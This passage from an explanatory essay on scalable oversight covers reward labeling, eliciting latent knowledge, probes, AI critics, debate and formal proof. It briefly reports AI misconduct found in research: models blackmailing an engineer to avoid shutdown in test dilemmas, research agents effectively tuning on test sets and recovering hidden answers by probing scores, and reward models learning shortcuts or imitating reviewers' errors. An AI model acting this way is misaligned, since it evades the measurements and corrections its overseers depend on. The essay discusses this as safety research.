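Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on mathematics and code. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on code, where it relied on the student's untrained judgments, which were much weaker. When the team applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and a production dataset, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not elicited the model's judgments well enough, since they had asked it only to answer A or B without reasoning first.

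The 0.97 is also somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. The result still shows that flawed labels can produce a far better judge of chat responses than earlier work had suggested. The same method may not work on other tasks, so a developer would need to test it on each one.

### Learning from easy cases

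Easy-to-hard experiments have often had better results. Hase and colleagues reported in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. In a setup closer to hybrid labeling, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on easier mathematics problems and used them to score solutions to harder ones, which helped the policy solve more of the hard problems.

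These results support the reply because they show that a reward model trained on easy problems can be useful on problems that none of its labels covered. In both studies, though, the criteria for a right answer are much the same at every level of difficulty. An arithmetic slip, for example, is an error in easy and hard problems alike. The company's hard pairs are different because the patches differ in security or in behavior under heavy load, and the labels on easy pairs may never have depended on either.

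### Two rules that fit the same labels

Even perfect labels on easy cases leave a deeper problem, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show if it takes some action. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, so the footage would look fine while something terrible happened. The system's internal calculations may contain information about the tampering, and the problem is how to get that information out.

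The obvious approach is to train a "reporter", a component that answers questions about what happened using the system's internal state. People supply correct answers for simple situations that they fully understand. The reporter could then learn either of two rules:

1. Report what is true.
2. Report what a person looking at the evidence would conclude.

Both rules give the same answer in every situation that people understand, so the training labels fit both equally well. They give different answers only in situations where people would be fooled.

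The same thing can happen with code patches. Suppose two patches fix the same login bug. Patch A checks the user's input before using it. Patch B is shorter and tidier, but it passes the input straight into a database query, which an attacker could exploit to read the whole database. A reward model that learned the first rule scores A higher, but one that learned the second rule scores B higher if reviewers tend to miss this flaw and like short patches.

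Suppose the company has 4,000 human labels on checkable pairs, all correct, and both rules fit all of them. On the 20,000 hard pairs, the first rule is always right and the second is right 60% of the time, as often as the reviewers would be. The company could not find out which rule its reward model had learned by testing it on checkable pairs.

Predictable mistakes by the reviewers make matters worse because they fit the second rule. Suppose reviewers mislabeled 1% of the 4,000 pairs, always by approving some familiar-looking pattern, and each rule scores its preferred patch three points higher. A label that contradicts a three-point lead adds exactly 3 more to the Bradley–Terry loss than one that agrees with it. The 40 mistakes therefore add 40 × 3 = 120 to the loss of the first rule and nothing to the loss of the second.

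Expert labels can reverse this. If the company trains on its security engineers' 200 verdicts on hard pairs, about 80 verdicts will contradict what a reviewer would have concluded. That adds 240 to the second rule's loss, twice the 120 that the reviewers' mistakes add to the first rule's loss. But a reward model could still learn to predict what a security engineer would conclude, and no label the company has would count against that rule.

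The AI labels favor another rule, which is to predict what the AI judge would prefer. The judge's 15,400 errors far outnumber the expert labels, and any that are consistent enough to predict reward a model for imitating the judge.

### Whether the true rule is simpler

Supporters can reply that, among the rules that fit the labels, training tends to find ones that are simple for the model, and the true rule may be simpler than one that predicts human judgments. To predict what a reviewer would conclude about a patch, a reward model has to represent the reviewer's habits and gaps in knowledge as well as something about the code. Burns and colleagues make the related argument that if the strong model already understands a task, training only has to bring out that understanding, so the right rule should be easy for the model to learn without large changes to it.

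Experiments with small-model teachers could also err in the opposite direction and make the problem look easier than it is. An advanced model's understanding of a program may be intricate and hard to translate into a verdict that people would recognize, while the typical reviewer's opinion may be easy to predict. Language models have read a great deal of human writing, including many mistaken opinions about code, so they probably represent what people would conclude much better than they represent the quirks of another small model. If so, the student in these experiments would be less able to imitate its teacher than if the teacher were human.

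*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a way to make "simple" precise. It measures the coherence of a set of answers by the probability the pretrained model assigns to all of them together. A more coherent set has a shorter description, meaning that a code based on the model's probabilities would need fewer symbols to write it down. Training can then trade fit to the labels against simplicity. In the company's example, the reviewers' 40 mistakes gave the imitation rule an advantage of 120 in fit, so the true rule would still win if its description were shorter by more than 120 in the same units.

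The theory shows that this approach works when the pretrained model's probabilities closely approximate the process that produced the data, which is a substantial condition. True answers should fit together well under the model's probabilities on subjects where most of what people have written is right, but for a class of flaws that most programmers overlook, the wrong answers people commonly give may fit together just as well.

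### Labels without people

The best evidence that models already represent the right rule comes from methods that use no human labels at all. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation. The large-scale algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) works as follows:

1. A pretrained model labels every example in a dataset.
2. Software finds labels that contradict each other and changes them to the most probable consistent set. For example, two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right.
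3. The software divides the examples into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on all the other groups and has that copy relabel the group.
4. It fixes any new contradictions, trains the model on the updated labels, and repeats the process from step 3.

Unsupervised elicitation methods keep a label if the rest of the dataset predicts it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for small training sets, models trained on labels from these methods have matched models trained on correct labels. That would be hard to explain if the models had no usable representation of the right answers.

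Other methods look for such a representation directly. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, rather than its written output. Interest in probes has grown as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning.

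Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels by requiring it to be consistent. It takes each statement twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The probe gives a probability of truth to each version, p₁ and p₂, and training minimizes

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for contradictory claims. The second is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

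A probe that predicts what a reviewer would conclude can pass this check equally well. If a reviewer would be 90% sure that patch b is safe, the probe gives 0.9 to "safe" and 0.1 to "not safe", which gives the same loss of 0.01. Any clear yes-or-no feature of a statement passes, even one unrelated to truth.

Richer consistency checks might do better because, unlike the truth, people's opinions about a complicated program can contradict each other across many related questions. But someone who hasn't noticed a flaw usually has consistent beliefs about the code, all of which assume it is safe.

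Entries to a prize competition run by the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, proposed another way to separate the two rules. A person who cannot see what happened will give the same answer whatever the truth is, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the visible evidence, then answers as if that story were true. Its answers would vary as required but reveal none of the system's hidden knowledge. This is a problem mainly when imitating a person is much simpler than translating the system's knowledge, which is also when developers most need the check.

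### Tests that try to break these methods

Canavan and colleagues suspected that the usual benchmarks overstated how well unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods work. They built datasets with three difficulties that real tasks are likely to have, and tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models. No method did well on all the datasets.

The first difficulty was a distracting feature that the model might represent more prominently than truth. The team took pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems and added a feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the feature was extra punctuation, most methods stayed within five percentage points of their normal accuracy. When the prompt instead described a character who agreed with the chosen solution, most lost more than ten points. This is a small version of the problem with the two rules, since the methods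 had started to pick out what the character believed.

Another test used politicians' statements, each with one label for whether it was true and an unrelated one for its political leaning. Nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the truth labels, even when the prompt asked about truth. In the company's case, a reward model could similarly learn to score patches by whether they look professional.

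The second difficulty was imbalance in the training data. Most real code is safe, so a training set may contain few or no examples of the unsafe code a developer wants to catch. Canavan and colleagues had the methods rank sequences of computer commands, some malicious. They scored the ranking by the chance that a safe sequence ranked above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, every method that learned from them scored 0.75 or less.

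The exception was an easy-to-hard probe, which the researchers trained only on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Its result was the most encouraging in the study. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 0.87 at telling safe commands from malicious ones, so something it learned from simple facts about numbers carried over to computer security. It scored only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, so this kind of transfer may improve with the model's ability. But this is a single result, and the same method failed the test on political statements.

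The third difficulty was questions with no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics solutions with political opinions, which a good method should give middling scores. Some methods ranked the mathematics well, but all were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. If reward models behave the same way, a developer cannot use high confidence to identify the hard cases where the easy labels have carried over.

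Combining unsupervised methods with easy labels, or averaging many probes, only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, and their models date from 2024, so newer systems may do better. Given their results, it is still hard to rely on transfer without testing it on the task in question.

### How far alignment training reaches

Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's conduct also depend on training carrying over to cases it didn't include. But they provide evidence about how a policy behaves, rather than how accurate a reward model is.

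In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training older Claude models not to do this. Training on similar dilemmas improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of the models' behavior. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though the test put the model itself in the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which states how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

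What the training examples taught seems to have mattered more than how closely they resembled the test. The hypothetical company could therefore try having its reviewers record why one patch is better, such as "this one checks its input", and training the reward model to give reasons along with scores. It is untested whether this would improve verdicts on hard pairs, since Kutasov and colleagues were not studying cases that people can't judge.

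*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also reports broad transfer. The best training methods that AI agents found for ten known problems, including deception and flattery, also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the researchers chose these problems partly because benchmarks can already measure them, and they contrast these problems with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge.

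By December 2026, Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was more pessimistic, writing that alignment training often transfers badly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The reports are compatible because a few methods can transfer well while most do not. In all of them, people could recognize the bad behavior once they saw it, so the reports show transfer to unfamiliar situations, which is easier to confirm than transfer to cases that people cannot judge.

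### Hiding a hard group

A developer can measure transfer directly by choosing a group of hard cases whose correct answers are known, hiding those answers during training, and then scoring the reward model on the group. This applies the idea of sandwiching to the training data. For example, the developer could use pairs of old patches in which one turned out, months or years later, to contain a security flaw. Flaws discovered after the language model's training data ends are better for this test, because the model may have memorized earlier ones.

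Suppose the company collects 1,000 such pairs. Reviewers who don't know the answers first record their best guesses, and 600 are right. The company then trains one reward model only on human labels for checkable pairs, to test transfer from easy cases. It trains a second on the full hybrid dataset, including the AI judge's labels on hard pairs, to test the scheme it would actually use. If the second model does worse on the hidden group, the AI labels are reducing accuracy there. The company trains a third model with correct labels on other hard pairs to find the performance ceiling.

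The company should score the pairs that reviewers got wrong separately, because they show whether the reward model imitates the reviewers:

| Reward model | Reviewers right (600 pairs) | Reviewers wrong (400 pairs) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with reviewers | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The company's (hypothetical) | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% |

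At 70%, the company's reward model is ten points more accurate than its reviewers. If the ceiling is 90%, its PGR is 0.33. But it did worse than chance on the 400 pairs that fooled the reviewers, so it still shares most of their mistakes. The company can find out whether training caused this by testing the original language model on the same pairs. If that model was right on 55% of them, training on the reviewers' labels made it less accurate on these pairs.

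The hidden group's labels have to stay hidden, and repeated scoring can reveal them. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, agents worked out the correct answers to some test cases by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. The company should therefore score its final reward model only once, and keep a second hidden group in case it makes changes and needs to test again.

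A reward model can also pass the test by using a shortcut. On the coding task, the agents learned to recognize which language model had written a solution and which models tended to be right. These shortcuts also worked on the separate, harder test problems, so testing on those problems did not reveal them. The company should check that the better patch in its hidden pairs isn't usually the longer one or the one by a particular author. It should also repeat the test with different kinds of flaw, hiding security flaws in one run and faults under heavy load in the next. Success on several kinds that it chose in advance would be much better evidence than success on one.

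If the reward model does well on the pairs that fooled reviewers, the scheme has achieved result (3). As with sandwiching, the test cannot show that this continues beyond what the best experts can judge. Somebody eventually found the flaw in every hidden pair, so a reward model that had learned to predict experts' eventual conclusions would get a perfect score. It would differ from a truthful one only on flaws that nobody has found. The company could sort its hidden pairs by how long the flaws took to find and see whether accuracy falls as they get harder. If it doesn't fall, that would be some reason for optimism about the undiscovered flaws, but there are no known answers to check those against. Canavan and colleagues warn that on such tasks an inadequate method may go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

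## Making more cases checkable by people

What people can check depends on the question and on their tools. A reviewer who can't tell which of two patches is safer may still be able to confirm that a particular line passes a user's input straight into a database query. The company can therefore ask its reviewers easier questions about the hard pairs, rather than hoping that labels on easy pairs carry over to them. If that works, AI labels can extend the results to pairs that nobody has looked at.

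### Critiques

An AI critic lists possible faults in an answer, and a person judges whether each one is real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that did this for code. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside the folder /safedir, and its code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. A programmer who had missed this could confirm it in a minute, since "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir".

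Training a critic requires knowing which critiques are right. OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, describe each one, and check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug was. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good.

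CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The people in these teams contributed by removing some of CriticGPT's nitpicks and imaginary bugs, though the teams' reviews still had a higher rate of them than reviews by people working alone.

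McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique, which led them to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Nobody trained a policy on the improved labels, and McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own.

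Suppose the hypothetical company runs a critic on its 20,000 hard pairs. Reviewers confirm a real flaw in the worse patch in 12,000 pairs, accept a false complaint about the better patch in 2,000, and still answer "cannot judge" in the other 6,000. The company gains 14,000 labels that are 86% right, on pairs where its reviewers' guesses were right 60% of the time. It can estimate the 86% to within about six points by having reviewers use the critic on the 200 pairs that the security engineers have already judged. It should also read the false complaints that reviewers accepted. If most of them concern the same kind of safe but unusual code, the reward model will learn to penalize that code. Reviewers have to check each complaint against the code because people who see an AI's reasons often adopt its mistakes, as Shi and colleagues found.

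OpenAI's later reviewer can search a whole codebase and run code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. It commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote alone, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. Trębacz and colleagues recommend against using one model both to advise people and to supply rewards. People stop reading comments from a reviewer that raises many false alarms, so a model that advises them should comment only when it is probably right. A model that supplies rewards should catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises some false alarms.

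As with other judges that can run code, a review with no complaints is weaker evidence than a confirmed bug. The reviewer and the code generator use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many bugs the reviewer caught, but only among those that people had already identified. When they cut the reviewer's thinking budget, its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code.

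Training critics has its own difficulties. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that a critic rewarded only for helpful feedback remained poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a weak critic to train a stronger model, and keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the stronger model's revised answer is correct. That filter needs an answer key, so on hard pairs the company would have to plant flaws, as OpenAI's contractors did, and planted flaws may not resemble the ones a policy produces.

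### Debate as a source of labels

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, either a person or another AI, who decides which side is right. The judge doesn't have to find the weak points alone, because each side will attack the other's. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for its answer unopposed.

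*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate gives better reward labels. One copy of a strong model wrote a solution and argued for it, and another copy, the critic, chose whether to agree. A weaker model then labeled the solution correct or incorrect. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. Judges saw the full problem and the solution, so debate could not help by revealing hidden information.

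They scored the labels by macro-F1, so that a judge could not do well by approving everything. For each of the two verdicts, F1 is

2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

where precision is the share of such verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of such cases that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 averages the two. The gains, in points out of 100, were:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Full debate over consultancy | Critic's opening over answer alone |
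|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In training, approving a wrong solution is more harmful than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards the policy for faulty work. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pairing's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, so the size of the gains is less certain than the pattern across pairings.

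The successful pairings were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points for itself. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one, when it tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead. A developer can test both conditions beforehand on problems with known answers. But five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

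Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts, so a single independent critique may be enough for labeling. Replies may matter more in training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge in their debate experiments, letting the solver answer the critic raised the policy's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. The judge still became less reliable as training went on.

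A better judge gained less from debate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the judge's score from the answer alone rose from 66 to 80, while its score with the critic's opening stayed at 85. Developers can't upgrade a human judge like this, so debate may help people more.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested this in experiments with 507 participants. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), before and after reading a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. The starting figure is low partly because the study aimed for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief. Even so, 57.6%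 is not far above guessing. Weighted voting by groups reached 65.3%, which is still too low for a company to want to train on the labels without further checks.

Debate helped weaker AI judges less reliably. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw to any judge helps only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw.

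### A flaw that neither side can point to

Debate has a deeper problem, known as obfuscated arguments. Suppose a policy gives a 100-step argument that its patch can never freeze under heavy load, and one step is wrong. The critic may have good reason to doubt the conclusion but be unable to identify the wrong step. The judge will approve bad patches if they side with the policy whenever this happens, but distrusting every long argument would lead them to reject good patches that need one.

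The critic can sometimes avoid the problem by refuting the conclusion directly. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics offered judges concrete things to check, such as an input on which a program failed. One such input shows that the program is incorrect, whichever step of the argument was wrong. This works only if the critic can find an input that triggers the fault.

Another reply is to change the rules of debate. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate, in which one side, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The estimator doesn't have to locate the error. If it gives each of 100 independent steps a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the argument would have a 90% chance. The verdict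 can thus depend on a difference of less than one percentage point per step, which may be too small for anyone to estimate. The protocol's guarantees therefore assume that honest arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion.

Some supporters reply that they never expected debate to work for systems of unlimited ability, and that obfuscated arguments won't be a serious obstacle for some time on the tasks they care about most. The company could test this on its own task by planting one error in each of several long arguments of different lengths and counting how often the critic finds it. If the critic succeeds less often as the arguments get longer, the results would show roughly where debate stops being useful.

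### Specialists who can rule answers out

Some cases are hard because they span more fields than any one person knows. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) ask each specialist only about their own field. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart.

The method needs a question with K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each case, the developer picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" gives a full label, while a "no" gives a weak label that rules out only one answer.

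Let A be the accuracy of the AI system under test, and let q be the share of weakly labeled cases where its answer is not the one that the specialist ruled out. A right answer is never ruled out. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and since the specialist was picked at random, it is the one ruled out with probability 1/(K − 1). So 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

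Yin and colleagues suggest debugging as one use. Suppose the fault in each of the company's faulty patches is in one of four components, and the AI judge has to name the component. Four engineers each know one component well, and the company sends each of 400 patches to one of them at random. In 100 cases the engineer finds the fault in their own component, which gives a full label. In the other 300 the engineer only rules that component out, which gives a weak label. The judge names the right component in 78 of the 100 fully labeled cases, so the first estimate of its accuracy is 78%. It names the ruled-out component in 24 of the 300 weakly labeled cases, so q, the share in which it avoids that component, is 0.92. The second estimate is therefore 3 × 0.92 − 2, or 76%.

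The company combines the estimates by weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance:

| | Estimate | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full labels | 78% | 0.78 × 0.22/100 = 0.00172 | 0.56 |
| Weak labels | 76% | 3² × 0.92 × 0.08/300 = 0.00221 | 0.44 |
| Combined | 77.1% | 0.00097 | |

Adding the weak labels to the full ones cuts the 95% margin of error from 8.1 points to 6.1. With K options and a system that is right a fraction A of the time, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A weak labels to match the precision of one full label. That is about 3.6 here, so the 300 weak labels give about as much precision as 83 full ones. With 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time, it would take 71 weak labels to match one full label.

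Yin and colleagues used no specialists in their experiments. They generated the weak labels from answer keys, so a "no" was never wrong. Under these conditions, the formulas worked as predicted, and on a set of medical abstracts the weak labels reduced the typical error of the estimate from 0.96 points to 0.73. They also used weak labels to guide an automated search for better AI agents, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

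They did not train a reward model, but weak labels could supply training pairs for one. If two responses name different components and an engineer rules out one component, the response naming the other is at least as accurate. Labeling that response as better can never rank a wrong answer above a right one, though both may be wrong. The method adds nothing to the company's usual comparison of two patches, because ruling out one patch already settles which is better. It also fails when a fault comes from two components interacting, since every engineer may truthfully answer "not mine".

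### Tests and experiments

A person may also be able to replace the whole judgment with a mechanical check. To compare two patches under heavy load, the company can run both on a simulated surge of traffic and record which one fails. The reviewer then has to judge whether the simulation resembles real traffic, which is much easier than predicting how the code will behave. As with a human-written reference answer, the company can reuse one good test for every patch for the same bug, so it can label thousands of pairs.

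The test itself may be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the arguments revealed that some tests did not match the written task. The company could have critics look for such mismatches in its own tests. Even a sound test covers only the conditions that someone thought to simulate.

### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every condition, including ones nobody thought of. Its author writes it in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before.

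In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are bits, 0 or 1, and whose values stay between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. In 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, for example, flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, while x₃'s is 0.01. The conjecture says that if a polynomial has degree d and variance v, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs.

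PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and that Lean accepted it. Researchers who had earlier settled a special case then read the proof and began writing a shorter version for experts. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), but he believed it because Lean had certified it and experts had gone through it.

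A person can thus trust a proof that they could not have produced and cannot yet follow. They still have to check that the statement Lean verified is the one they care about and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, but this takes far less reading than the full proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading them at one line per second would take more than six months without a break.

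In mathematics, this is result (3), trustworthy labels on cases that people cannot judge, and it holds even if experts never come to understand those cases. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that some of the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean certificates when almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on one of those problems, found its proof so unclear that she compared it to the work of someone on psychedelics. Lean checks correctness but not clarity, so a policy rewarded only for accepted proofs will not learn to write readable ones.

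The same limit applies to any goal that nobody has stated formally. Suppose the company asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, because the company didn't require the output to contain the original items. Stating formally that a program has no security flaw is much harder, because it takes a precise description of the machine, the network and everything an attacker might do. The company could instead prove narrower properties, such as that no user input reaches a database query unchecked. There is no formal statement of what makes an answer considerate or a research plan promising, so neither can be proved.

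### What the mixing of labels adds

Skeptics of hybrid labeling are right that the extra reach of these methods doesn't come from mixing human and AI labels. In each method, the correct verdict on a hard case comes from another source, such as a critic finding the line, a specialist ruling out a component, a simulation crashing, or Lean accepting a proof. The company would have those verdicts even if it never trained on another AI label.

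Supporters can reply that a few thousand verdicts are no use to a policy until they affect the reward on the millions of outputs that nobody checks. The best evidence comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, who trained reward models that write a critique before choosing the better of two responses. Such a model can choose correctly for a bad reason, since a guess is right half the time. Li and colleagues had human critiques for 12,000 pairs and only the preferred response for another 48,000. From the human critiques, a helper model learned to list the points that a good critique of any pair should cover. The reward model then earned credit for choosing correctly and extra credit of up to a fixed amount, in proportion to

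2m/(2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points its critique got right, u the number it missed and e the number it got wrong.

With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the base model, the resulting reward model averaged 70.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4 for one trained on the preferred responses alone. When Li and colleagues used the lists only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the average was again 67.4, so the whole gain depended on spreading what people had written to pairs they had not critiqued. A policy trained with the full method also scored higher on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, at 21.4 against 19.2. But all 60,000 pairs already had a preference label, and the critiques covered ordinary requests. The experiment therefore shows that AI can spread human judgments, but not that those judgments stay reliable on cases people can't check.

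These methods also let the company check more hard pairs with the money that hybrid labeling saves. If a reviewer with a critic costs $15 a pair, the $300,000 saved on checkable pairs would cover all 20,000 hard pairs, instead of the 2,000 that security engineers could judge for the same sum. But each round of training produces new hard pairs, and the company may not be able to pay reviewers every time. If it can't, it would have to train the AI judge on the confirmed flaws and let it label the new pairs.

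To measure what that last step contributes, the company can train reward models with and without the new AI labels and compare their accuracy on its hidden hard pairs. If the labels raise accuracy, they have extended people's verdicts to cases people didn't judge. If they lower it, the judge has learned to imitate the confirmed complaints without learning to find the flaws.
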